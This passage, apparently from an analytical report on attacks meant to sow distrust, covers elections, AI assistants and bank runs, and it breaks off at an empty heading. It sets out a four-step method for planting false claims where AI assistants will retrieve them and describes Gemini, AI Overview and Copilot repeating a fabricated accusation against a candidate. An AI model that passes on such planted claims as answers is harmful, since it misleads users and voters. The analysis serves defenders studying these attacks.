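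AI-written bug reports can cause the same overload without any hostile intent. Volunteers maintain much of the software in wide use, and some projects pay people who find security flaws. People hoping to be paid have used AI models to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, received so many poor reports that they stopped offering payments in early 2026. Most of the senders wanted money, so removing the reward was a reasonable response. But it would have little effect on someone who wanted to exhaust the maintainers, and it may also discourage people who find real flaws.

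Public comments have a similar weakness, because US agencies generally have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. As a test, a student named Max Weiss used a language model in 2019 to submit about a thousand comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program, then told the agency and withdrew them. Companies and campaigners who submit comments under other people's names are usually outcome-seeking, because they want a particular rule to pass or fail. But citizens who learn that many comments are fake may still reasonably doubt that the agency listens to the real ones.

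The checker's response can do further damage. If an agency stops taking comments online, or a software project refuses reports from strangers, it loses information it needs. An attacker might be satisfied with that result even if every fake submission failed.

### Crowds of AI personas

Attackers can also flood a discussion with invented people. Older networks of fake accounts often repeated the same text, which helped investigators connect them. Researchers now worry about "swarms" of AI personas that each have their own history and style and answer real users, but still push a shared message. Readers might mistake this for broad agreement among strangers. In Farrell and Schneier's terms, people would lose common knowledge of who is real and what other citizens think.

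A recent campaign used part of this method. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users generated posts criticizing US data centers. They wrote their instructions in Chinese and posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds on several platforms. They coordinated their posts and lied about who was speaking, so the campaign meets both parts of the test for telling attackers from critics. But human operators still requested the posts, so it was far from an autonomous swarm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* describes the result as "basically nothing".

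Exposing such a campaign can still hurt real people. Many Americans have their own reasons to oppose a data center near their homes, such as noise or electricity prices. A developer could now dismiss them as Chinese bots, which would be another form of the liar's dividend. OpenAI needs data centers, so it has an interest in how this debate turns out. That is a good reason for outside researchers to examine the evidence, though it doesn't make OpenAI's findings wrong.

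### Contaminating what AI assistants read

AI assistants often search the web before they answer a question about the news. An attacker can take advantage of this in four steps:

1. The attacker publishes a false claim, or builds a source that looks reliable.
2. The claim spreads before trustworthy outlets have covered it.
3. An assistant finds the claim and little or nothing that contradicts it.
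4. The assistant repeats the claim as an answer, so the user may never see where it came from.

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. The man whose identity it used said he was not the person shown, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group with a history of posting fake whistleblower videos.

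The next morning, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the accusation. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterm elections.

The assistants failed partly because they had few other sources. Breaking news almost always creates a "data void", a subject on which reliable information doesn't exist yet. The assistants could still have warned users that the accusation came from an unverified video. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach the assistants or simply benefited from their mistakes. NewsGuard's tests also don't show how many voters asked an assistant about Talarico, so the video may have reached far more people directly than through an assistant.

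Storm-1516 had tried almost the same trick in 2024, when it circulated a video that used a former student's stolen identity to accuse Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of misconduct. The AI Incident Database describes the video as an impersonation made without AI, though people first took it for a deepfake.

Tests of how often assistants repeat Russian disinformation give very different results. Lawfare cites a July 2024 NewsGuard audit in which ten leading AI models repeated narratives from Storm-1516 31.75% of the time. Researchers who later tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 found disinformation in only 5% of answers. The two tests used different models and questions, so the gap doesn't prove that assistants improved. NewsGuard also probes for failures, so its figure is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see.

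Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's disputed view that the Moscow-based Pravda network publishes falsehoods mainly to influence chatbots rather than readers. The later test, which measured the 5% rate, found little evidence that this kind of "grooming" works. Data voids may explain many of the failures instead, as they probably do in the Talarico case. This is somewhat reassuring for everyday questions, but less so for questions asked on the first day of a scandal.

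Some attackers build a whole institution rather than make a single claim. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, whose users promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute presented itself as an expert community in Israel, and its website listed famous thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It also published a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia.

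OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article, about migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic platforms.

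In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the institute strongly rejected the French newspaper Le Monde's description of it as a fake think tank. The statement didn't address UNICEF's denial that it had partnered with the institute. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

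Many of the institute's articles were copies of real academic work, some under the wrong names. Fact-checking them might therefore not have exposed the operation, but asking the supposed authors would have. OpenAI's account gives no example of an AI assistant relying on the institute, but an assistant might find and trust a fabricated paper on a real academic platform.

The operators of an Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real media outlets published under fake journalists' names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). An AI assistant that prefers established outlets would have no obvious reason to reject those articles.

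### Planting a belief or spreading doubt

The Talarico video and the Internet Research Agency's boast were both false, but the video was meant to make voters believe something about one candidate, while the boast was meant to make them doubt the whole election. Defenders need to distinguish these aims because a response that stops one kind of attack can help the other.

| | Planting a belief | Spreading doubt |
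|---|---|---|
| What the audience should conclude | A particular claim is true | It is impossible to know what is true |
| Typical content | One story, told consistently | Many stories, which may contradict each other |
| Effect of exposing the deception | Usually reduces the benefit | May increase it |
| What to measure | Belief in the false claim | Belief in true claims on the same subject |

A fake video can help an attacker whether or not people believe it. If voters believe the accusation against Talarico, the attacker has damaged a candidate. If they learn that the video was fake and that Google's tools repeated it, they may be less likely to trust the next true accusation or the next answer from an AI assistant. These outcomes probably aren't equally valuable to the attacker, since a group that mainly wants a candidate to lose would much rather people believed the video.

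Contradictory stories are a useful clue to a planned attack, but they don't prove one, because several people with different mistaken theories can produce the same confusion without any plan. A single consistent story can also spread doubt, as in perception hacking, where the attacker plants the belief that manipulation is everywhere. The defender should ask what the audience would do if it believed the claim. People who believe a lie about a candidate will probably vote for someone else, while people who believe that thousands of fake accounts decided the election may stop accepting results altogether.

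### Small audiences and small effects

Many influence operations reach few people. The Burke Institute's social media posts typically got few views, although the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of the third of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far such campaigns spread. Operations in this category appear on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences. The Decoder reports that in an earlier OpenAI study, none of the networks using the company's models attracted much genuine interaction.

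Reaching people also doesn't necessarily change their minds. Schiff and colleagues note that some scholars expect fake news to have modest effects because it makes up a small part of what most people read, and many of its readers are already strong partisans. If a tenth of the 850,000 people who saw the Talarico video were Texas voters, and it changed the votes of 1% of them, that would be 850 votes in a state where millions vote. That could matter in an extremely close race, but not in most.

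There are reasons not to dismiss the threat entirely. Investigators can count only the operations they find, and they may miss the most skillful ones. Companies that report on the misuse of their own products may prefer to say that it achieved little. Many small operations could also have a combined effect on trust that studies of single operations would miss, but this is hard to test, and a defender shouldn't treat it as established.

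Fear of misinformation can grow much faster than exposure to it. In a 2019 survey, 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes. Major US newspapers published 1,979 articles mentioning fake news, misinformation or disinformation in 2010, and 9,012 in 2017. Some of that coverage was justified, but it also gave perception hackers an audience that already expected manipulation.

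### When warnings lower belief in true news

When defenders warn people about false information, they may also make them doubt true information. Researchers tested this in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, with about 2,000 people in each place. Six groups each saw a different message in a realistic social media post, and a control group saw none. Two messages were fact-checks, two gave tips for reading the news, and two were news items about misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

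In the United States, five of the six messages lowered belief in false claims, but four also lowered belief in true ones. A fact-check that emphasized who had made the false claim reduced belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true ones. A news item about the dangers of misinformation, without context about how common it is, reduced both by nearly the same amount. Tips on spotting biased news lowered belief in true claims without significantly lowering belief in false ones. The overall pattern was similar in Poland, but none of the effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant.

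Because most news is true, even a small loss of belief in true news can outweigh the benefit of reducing belief in false news. The political scientist Emma Hoes, who led the research, made this point about many Western democracies in a University of Zurich announcement. Suppose someone sees 1,000 news stories, 960 true and 40 false. If a warning lowers their belief in false stories by 15 percentage points and in true stories by five, they reject six more false stories but also 48 more true ones.

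The title of a later talk, Hoes's *The Cure Worse Than the Disease* (2026), suggests that such measures may do more harm than good overall. The experiment doesn't settle whether they do, because the calculation above treats every story as equally important, and believing in a fake cancer cure can do far more harm than doubting a true report about a tax cut.

In the United States, both fact-checks also did better than the other messages at improving discernment, meaning how well people told true claims from false ones. The version that focused on the claim rather than on who made it lowered belief in false claims without significantly lowering belief in true ones. But most comparisons between the older and newer versions of each message showed no significant difference, so this is only weak evidence that the wording matters.

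Another reply is that the harm is temporary. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the benefits. Most of the messages also had no effect on trust in institutions such as the media. People may just have been more cautious for a few minutes after reading a warning. But testing a single message can't show what years of repeated warnings would do, and a defender who repeats warnings to keep the benefits may also renew the harm.

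These results favor correcting specific claims over general warnings that people can't trust what they see. They also suggest waiting to correct a false claim until it has an audience. An election office that holds a press conference about a rumor with 200 views will probably spread it. Once hundreds of thousands of people have seen a fake video, silence leaves a data void, and AI assistants may repeat the fake. The office then needs to publish a correction quickly, identify the claim, say how far it has spread and link to evidence that people can check. A bank facing a false rumor must also choose between waiting and correcting it, but may have only a few hours to decide.

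## Mapping attacks on banks and markets

A false rumor that a bank is about to fail can come true because people believe it, unlike a false rumor about an election, which can't change the ballots. If enough depositors expect the bank to fail and withdraw their money, it may fail even if it was sound before the rumor.

### How a sound bank can fail

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard explanation of bank runs in 1983. A bank lets customers withdraw their deposits at any time, but lends most of the money out for years. This normally works, because few customers need their money on the same day. But the bank can't call in its loans overnight, and if it has to sell them in a hurry, it gets less than they are worth.

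Suppose 100 depositors have £1 each in a bank, which holds £20 in cash and £80 in loans that borrowers will repay in full. The bank is solvent because its assets cover the £100 it owes. But anyone buying the loans today would pay only 60% of their value, or £48. If all the depositors ask for their money at once, the bank can pay only £68. The first 68 people in line get their £1 back and the other 32 get nothing.

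Depositors who stay begin to lose money once more than 20 others have left, because the bank then has to sell loans at a loss.

| Depositors who withdraw | Loans the bank must sell | What each remaining depositor eventually gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | £1 |
| 30 | £16.67 | About 90p |
| 50 | £50 | 60p |
| 68 | £80 | Nothing |

When depositors all expect only a few withdrawals, leaving their money in is safe and the bank survives. If they expect a rush instead, each has good reason to withdraw early, and the bank fails even though its loans are just as good. An attacker can therefore make the bank fail just by changing what depositors expect one another to do.

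Even a depositor who knows a rumor is false has a reason to withdraw if other people seem to believe it. Banks depend on shared expectations much as elections depend on common political knowledge. To stop a run, the bank has to reassure depositors publicly, so that each knows the others have heard the same evidence.

Deposit insurance changes these expectations. If the government insures 80 of the depositors and they stay, the bank can pay the other 20 from its cash without selling any loans. Those 20 then have no reason to hurry, and the insurer pays nothing. If only 40 are insured, the other 60 can still start a run. The bank would have to sell £66.67 of loans to pay them, leaving £13.33 to cover £40 of insured deposits. The insurer would have to pay the missing £26.67.

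Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank popular with technology startups, had too little deposit insurance to prevent a run. *Stablecoins and the Emerging Hybrid Monetary Ecosystems* (2025) applies Diamond and Dybvig's model to the bank's failure in March 2023. Depositors stayed calm despite the bank's large unrealized losses until it announced a loss and an emergency attempt to raise capital. Most had no guarantee of getting their money back. They withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025). After the authorities guaranteed every deposit, the panic subsided and money flowed into the bank's government-run successor.

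SVB's losses were real, however, so its depositors had better reasons to leave than the depositors in the example. If the example bank's £80 of loans were worth only £60, it could never repay everyone, and a rumor that it was in trouble would be accurate. A bank that blames a run on an attacker should therefore be able to show that its loans are good.

### Social media and the 2023 runs

There is no good evidence that the run on SVB was an attack, but it shows how quickly depositors can now influence each other. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) studied Twitter's role in the run. People may tweet about a bank because its shares are falling, so the researchers ranked banks by how much people had tweeted about them before the run. In the August 2025 revision, banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value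 during the run than other banks. The difference was 6.6 points in the June 2023 version.

Twitter seems to have made existing weaknesses worse. Deposit outflows in that quarter were larger at banks that combined high Twitter exposure with the usual risks, such as uninsured deposits and losses on investments. In the revised paper, Cookson and colleagues also found that attention on Twitter predicted a bank's losses, especially when users retweeted posts widely, but that a negative tone did not amplify the risk. This fits the model, since a widely shared post is a sign that other depositors are watching. But the evidence on tone is unsettled, because in the earlier version they had found that share prices fell immediately after negative tweets.

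The study relies mostly on share prices because hourly data on withdrawals weren't available. Banks that people tweet about may also differ in other ways. SVB's customers included many startup founders who knew each other and shared investors, so the news would probably have spread quickly without Twitter. The study found clear examples of misinformation during the run, but also found that retweets were often informative.

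*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates a bank run with AI models as depositors and uses tweets from the 2023 banking crisis to set how easily panic spreads between banks. Talk about SVB spilled over to one regional bank only about a fifth as strongly as to First Republic, which had a similar balance sheet and failed in May 2023. The contrast is extreme because the researchers chose the regional bank for its low spillover. Still, it suggests that to judge its exposure to rumors, a bank needs to know how closely its depositors are connected to each other and to customers of other banks, as well as what is on its balance sheet.

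### Rumors written by AI

In February 2025, Say No to Disinfo, a UK research company, and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of AI-generated rumors about banks. They showed examples to UK bank customers and asked whether they would move their money. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% of 500 people said they were extremely likely to do so, and 27.2% somewhat likely. The two organizations projected from these answers that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. With an average balance of £8,267, those people would move about £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people also shared the rumor. The study's most quoted estimate is that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million.

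The projection assumes that people would do what they say. Of every 1,000 people surveyed, 336 were "extremely likely" to move their money, so the figure of 405 assumes that all of them would act, along with some of the "somewhat likely" group. The projection also assumes that one person would read each advertisement as carefully as a survey participant would. The survey didn't observe either step. If, for illustration, only one viewer in 100 took in the message and only one in ten of the people expected to act did so, the £3.3 million would shrink to about £3,300.

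The average balance of £8,267 is another reason for doubt. UK deposit insurance covered £85,000 per person at each bank at the time, and has covered £120,000 since December 2025, so someone with the average balance had almost nothing to lose by staying. People may not know about the insurance or may not want to wait for compensation, but a reminder about it might stop many of them from leaving. The headline figures also include no comparison with people who saw no rumor, some of whom may have been thinking of switching banks anyway.

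OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the UK study as a hazard because it describes no actual bank run caused by AI. The study is reasonable evidence that AI can quickly produce rumors that worry people. In one test, the researchers generated 1,000 tweets in under a minute. The study is weak evidence about how much money customers would withdraw. An attacker would probably do better to wait until a bank was already in the news and its customers had other reasons to be nervous.

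### Bank Sepah and Nobitex

Two attacks in Iran in June 2025 came during a war with Israel, when people were already anxious about money. On June 17, hackers attacked Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that handles soldiers' salaries and pensions. A group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the bank's data. According to *Israel-tied Predatory Sparrow hackers are waging cyberwar on Iran's financial system* (Greenberg, 2025), the group had previously disabled thousands of gas station payment systems and set a steel mill on fire.

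Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) relays an account by Hamidreza Amouzegar, an engineer at Dotin, which supplies software to Iranian banks. The attack knocked Sepah's main data center offline and did the same damage to its backup site. It also hit another bank, Pasargad. After failures in 2022, Dotin had built a suitcase-sized data center that can briefly keep card payments running. Pasargad already had one and restored limited services by early on June 19. Sepah didn't, so engineers had to rebuild its system from partial backups, and its cards began to work again by June 20.

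Amouzegar dates Sepah's full recovery to June 27, but two days later Iran International reported that both banks' online services and cash machines were still largely down. Amouzegar, whose firm carried out the repairs, had reason to overstate the recovery, while Iran International, which opposes the Iranian government, had reason to understate it.

Customers sent Iran International messages saying that their cards had stopped working and cash machines were empty. One man in Tehran had tried ten machines without finding any cash. A veteran couldn't withdraw his pension while his children were trying to leave the city. Iran's central bank said services were operating normally, but Sepah cardholders could see that this was untrue.

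The next day Predatory Sparrow attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which says it has 11 million customers. The attackers took about $90 million, or $100 million by the exchange's estimate, and then made the money unusable. A cryptocurrency address is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a secret key, and only someone with the key can spend the money held there. Anyone who wants an address containing a particular word has to try keys until one produces a match, and each extra letter multiplies the work.

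The attackers sent the money to addresses containing a long insult to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's military. The analytics firm Elliptic, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, concluded that the attackers couldn't have had the keys to these addresses, because no one could find keys for phrases that long. An Elliptic researcher told The Independent (*Pro-Israel hackers ‘burn’ $100m from Iran’s biggest crypto exchange*, 2025) that the firm had never seen this kind of attack, and that even political hackers don't usually give up the chance to make money.

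The attackers stated some of their motives publicly. They called Nobitex a tool for financing terrorism and evading sanctions (Weiss, *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million*, 2025) and described Bank Sepah in similar terms (Axios, *Pro-Israel hackers claim cyberattack on Iranian bank*, 2025). They also tried to start a run. The JC reports that they promised to publish Nobitex's source code within 24 hours and warned that any assets still there would be at risk. They also told Iranians, "Withdraw your funds before it is too late" (dusiznies, *How Israel-Aligned Hackers Hobbled Iran’s Financial System*, 2025, a blog's copy of a Wall Street Journal article).

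The claim that the group wanted Iranians to lose faith in their whole financial system is an inference. The group may mainly have wanted to cut off the government's money, which would make it an outcome-seeking attacker that used distrust as one of its methods. Iran International's *Hackers targeted officials active on Iranian crypto exchange, source says* (2025) supports this narrower reading but relies on a single unnamed source. Israel's role is also unproven. Researchers have often linked the group to Israel, and Nobitex's chief executive, Amir Rad, accused the Israeli government of supporting the attack but declined to provide proof.

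Nobitex went offline after the theft, so its customers couldn't have followed the advice to withdraw right away. It promised to cover their losses from a reserve fund and reopened in stages from late June. *Understanding Nobitex*, by TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, reports that incoming volume fell by more than 70% from a year earlier. Nobitex also gathered about $2.7 million in bitcoin from more than 100 long-unused wallets, probably to help it reopen.

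The attack is only one possible cause of the fall in volume. ForkLog's *Iran’s Cryptocurrency Transactions Drop by 11% Over Seven Months* reports that volume across the whole country was down more than 50% year on year in June and 76% in July, and that the decline had already deepened after April. The war and the government's internet shutdown would have reduced trading in any case. TRM Labs' *Inside the Nobitex Hack* (2025) reports that outflows from Nobitex rose by more than 150% in a week, but attributes this to the fighting.

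Nobitex survived, and ABC News' *US sanctions Iran’s largest digital asset exchange Nobitex and 3 others* (2026) still described it as the country's largest exchange when the US government sanctioned it in June 2026. TRM Labs saw large transfers at Nobitex when the US and Israel struck Iran in February 2026, but judged them to be routine movements between the exchange's own wallets rather than customers leaving. Nobitex's survival doesn't prove that customers trust it. It handled over 87% of Iran's cryptocurrency transactions in the first seven months of 2025, so many Iranians may have used it because they had few alternatives.

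The evidence for a wider bank run is weaker. Doran and Riboua (2025), in *Predatory Sparrow Hacks Iran's Financial System*, claim that panic led to a run on all of Iran's banks, including Bank Melli, which the hackers hadn't touched. The summary on their own page says only that the attack "reportedly caused a bank run". Empty cash machines at other banks fit their claim, but people also withdraw cash when bombs are falling or when their cards don't work. Doran and Riboua also cite a 12% fall in Iran's currency after the first day of the war, but that was several days before the attack on Sepah. They recommend such attacks as a tool for the US government, so they have a reason to describe this one as effective.

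### The Binance theft

Around October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They took 70 times as much as Nobitex lost, and they clearly wanted to keep it. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes thousands of apparently automated transactions that hid the money's origin and exchanged it for coins that the thieves could turn into ordinary money. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, but President Trump said it wasn't yet clear that North Korea was responsible. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that US authorities have linked the group to earlier thefts meant to raise money for the North Korean government.

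The New Indian Express' *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion* (2026) reports that news of the theft caused most major cryptocurrencies to fall sharply. The thieves had no reason to welcome this, since it reduced the value of what they had stolen. Publicity also helped the FBI ask exchanges to block the thieves' addresses. The Nobitex attackers wanted publicity and had nothing left to launder, so blocking their addresses would have been useless.

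Binance bought tokens with its own money to replace 90% of what it had lost. This probably reassured customers as deposit insurance does, because people who expect to be repaid have less reason to rush to withdraw their money. But an exchange that promises to cover every loss and then runs out of money would give its customers a good reason to leave.

### Three older cases

Attackers can also disrupt banks and markets without taking or destroying any money. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes.

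In June 2014, depositors rushed to withdraw money from two large Bulgarian banks. The central bank took control of Corporate Commercial Bank on June 20. A week later, customers withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €400 million) from First Investment Bank in one day, after messages circulated that banks were about to fail. Officials described an organized attack, and police arrested several people. But Corporate Commercial Bank turned out to have a huge shortfall in its accounts and lost its license that November. First Investment Bank survived with government support, so a rumor that banks were failing may have been largely wrong about it while understating the problems at Corporate Commercial Bank.

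On February 15, 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers flooded the websites of Ukraine's defense ministry and two large banks with traffic. Some Ukrainians also received text messages saying that cash machines weren't working, and the police said this was false. Someone who couldn't open their bank's app had a reason to believe the message. Services mostly returned within hours, and no major bank run followed.

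| Case | Mechanism | Duration | Loss | Motive on record | Motive inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP tweet, 2013 | False news from a trusted account | Minutes | About $136 billion in share value, briefly | The Syrian Electronic Army, which supported Syria's government, claimed the attack | Attention, or damage to the news agency; no public evidence of trading on the fall |
| Bulgaria, 2014 | Messages about weak banks, one of them truly insolvent | Days; months for one bank's depositors | One bank; large withdrawals from another | Officials alleged an organized campaign | Business or political rivalry |
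| Ukraine, 2022 | Blocked websites and false text messages | Hours | No reported theft of deposits | None stated; the US and UK blamed Russian military intelligence for the website attacks | Panic before the invasion |
| Bank Sepah, 2025 | Destroyed data | Days to weeks | Records and access to money | Punishing a bank that served the armed forces | Wider distrust of Iran's government and banks |
| Nobitex, 2025 | Destroyed funds and a public call to withdraw | Offline for days, then a staged return | About $90 million | Punishing sanctions evasion; urging customers to leave | Wider distrust of Iran's financial system |
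| Binance, 2026 | Theft | Days of laundering after the theft | About $6.3 billion | None stated by the thieves | Revenue for North Korea |

The AP tweet affected the most wealth of the six cases, but for the shortest time, because reporters at the White House could immediately say that nothing had happened. Bank Sepah's customers couldn't be reassured that way, because their cards didn't work. How long the damage lasts seems to depend less on how alarming the original message was than on how quickly people can check the facts and whether anything is really broken. The cases can only suggest this pattern, because there are just six and researchers and reporters noticed them for being dramatic.

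### A fall in Bitcoin without an attack

In the first week of December 2026, Bitcoin lost about a quarter of its value although nobody had attacked it. According to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report based on the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, the US National Security Agency first urged organizations to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography. Posts by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, and the investor Martin Shkreli then made people more worried about Bitcoin wallets, and the price fell to about $41,400.

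On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these were not an immediate threat to the public. The price rose to $44,600. Confirmation of a real problem seems to have calmed the market, probably because the rumors had been worse. Shkreli had claimed that OpenAI could make ordinary computers as efficient as quantum computers at the relevant mathematics, but OpenAI researchers denied this.

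Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, judges that the statement did little to stop the losses. But the article gives a price of around $46,500 on December 7, which was higher than the price just after the statement. Bitcoin had also been falling since September, so fears about cryptography can't explain the whole decline.

Borrowed money made the fall steeper. Exchanges automatically close a trader's position when losses use up the money the trader put down, and the forced sales push the price lower. Within 24 hours, exchanges closed $4.48 billion of positions this way, including $3.66 billion of bets that prices would rise. As in a bank run, one person's exit made it more likely that others would have to sell.

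Some of the lost confidence may have been justified. An analyst at the bank Standard Chartered estimated that about two million bitcoins are in wallets that would be at risk if someone found a way to calculate secret keys from public ones. There is no public evidence that anyone can do this to Bitcoin today. But the two companies didn't say which systems were affected, so outsiders couldn't check how serious the problem was. Keeping those details secret gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses, but it also lets anyone claim to know that the problem is worse.

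### Safeguards that don't depend on motive

Deposit insurance works equally well whether an attacker wants to steal money, hurt a rival bank or cause panic for its own sake, because it reduces what depositors have to lose. Its main weakness is the limit on coverage. Large business accounts often exceed it, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank, and cryptocurrency exchanges usually fall outside such schemes. Insurance also gives depositors less reason to watch for bad management, so regulators have to do more of the monitoring.

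Central bank lending doesn't depend on motive either. In the example with 100 depositors, the central bank could lend £80 against the loans. The bank could then pay everyone who asked, and repay the central bank as borrowers repaid their loans. But if the loans were only worth £50, the central bank could lose £30, so it has to judge within hours whether the bank is sound. Bulgaria's currency rules restricted its central bank's lending, so the government arranged a credit line of 3.3 billion leva with the European Commission's approval.

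Trading halts give people time to check a claim before they act on it. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. The AP tweet moved prices by only about 1%, too little to trigger a halt, though the market soon recovered. Bitcoin trades around the clock on many exchanges with no common halt, which is one reason forced sales can continue unchecked.

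Other safeguards look for someone who profits. Market regulators search for people who bet on a fall shortly before bad news, which could expose an investor planning a Goldfinger attack but not an attacker who makes no trades. EU law prohibits spreading false information about shares even when the person doesn't trade, but investigators would need another lead, such as records from the platform where the rumor began. Searching for suspicious bets is still worthwhile, because finding one would reveal a profit motive, and finding none is weak evidence of a different motive.

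The UK study recommends that banks monitor social media in real time and combine this with withdrawal data. This would detect a run whatever its cause. It could also produce false alarms, since customers complain about banks every day.

None of these measures restores access when a bank's computers fail. Insured customers of Bank Sepah still couldn't buy food with cards that didn't work, whereas Pasargad's spare system had some payments working again within two days. Backups help against every attacker and against accidents. Dawn's *Iran says limited cyberattack disrupts services at four banks, state media says* (2026) reports that after another cyberattack, on four other Iranian banks in June 2026, officials said nobody had deleted data or reached customers' information. Customers who remembered the central bank's false reassurance a year earlier had reason to doubt this one until their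 own cards worked.

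## Running a red-team exercise with this attacker

Iran's central bank said services were normal while customers' cards weren't working. Press officers who have rehearsed a similar situation are less likely to make the same mistake. But in many crisis exercises, the referees stop scoring at about the point where an attacker who wants to create distrust begins to gain.

### What existing exercises count as success

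Election offices mostly use tabletop exercises, in which staff talk or play through an invented crisis without touching real systems. In *An Exercise in Consistency*, Lynch (2026) describes Iowa's exercises, which 248 people attended in 2026, and says their ultimate goal is uninterrupted voting. In one example of success, a vote center lost power and staff used laptops on battery to check in voters until a generator arrived. This is a good goal for a storm or a power cut, but an election could meet it even if half the county disbelieved the count.

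Financial exercises pay more attention to communication. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) describes a day in November 2018 when 29 major firms and market operators responded to a simulated cyberattack. The industry prepared joint public statements in under an hour. The Bank treats good communication as vital to customers' confidence, but it reports no test of whether customers would have believed the statements.

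SIFMA, a US trade association for securities firms, used a scenario closer to this attacker's methods (SIFMA, 2026). In November 2025, about 1,000 participants responded to a simulated hurricane, a severed transatlantic cable and a ransomware attack on a clearinghouse. In the scenario, a foreign state then claimed on social media that it had caused the last two. Nearly two thirds of participants were highly confident that their organization could cope with several crises at once, but we can't infer from this what their customers would have thought.

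EU law requires a much more realistic test of large banks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), testers attack a bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks without telling the staff who defend them. The testers succeed if they reach "flags", agreed objectives in the computer systems that support important services. If someone notices the attack, a small control team inside the bank finds a way to continue the test in secret and, where necessary, keeps word of the attack from spreading.

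That precaution is sensible, because a test shouldn't frighten real customers. But it also leaves out how managers, reporters and customers react to the news, which matters most to a distrust-seeker. The regulation leaves some room to add this attacker. A bank can consider a service's symbolic or political status when deciding what to test, and one of its scenarios may involve a speculative threat. The bank would still need its own measure of success, since reaching a flag may not matter to someone who wants publicity.

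AI red-teaming has a similar gap. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI describes it as structured testing to find flaws such as inaccurate or harmful outputs. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic researchers asked people to make a model say something harmful and rate how well they had succeeded. But someone who wants the public to distrust the model's developer may only need to fake a screenshot of a harmful answer.

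The closest precedent is Operation Blackout, a series of election exercises run by the security company Cybereason. In the November 2019 exercise, veteran law enforcement officers defended a fictional city against a team of hackers and academics, who were not allowed to attack voting equipment. It ended with 32 simulated deaths and 200 simulated injuries, and the defenders cancelled the election.

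Cybereason's *Operation Blackout Summary of Events* (2019) concludes that the attackers' main mission "failed due to overkill" and that neither side won. Security Boulevard's *Simulation Shows Elections’ Soft Security Underbelly* (2019) reports that the defenders won because the attackers hadn't influenced the outcome. The attackers thought they had done enough to undermine any future election. Cybereason describes no measure of what voters believed, so there was no way to settle the disagreement.

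The attackers had clearer instructions in a 2020 exercise. According to PC Magazine's *Election War Games How I Tried to Undermine Democracy* (2020), their task was to create lasting doubt about the result rather than to disrupt the vote or help a candidate. But a Cybereason executive still judged what each move achieved. In another exercise that August, the defenders stopped every attack. Even so, The Christian Science Monitor quotes a Cybereason co-founder who thought the same attacks would be "very, very effective" at creating distrust. The co-founder may be right, but Cybereason sells security products and has an interest in saying so.

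### Preparing the exercise

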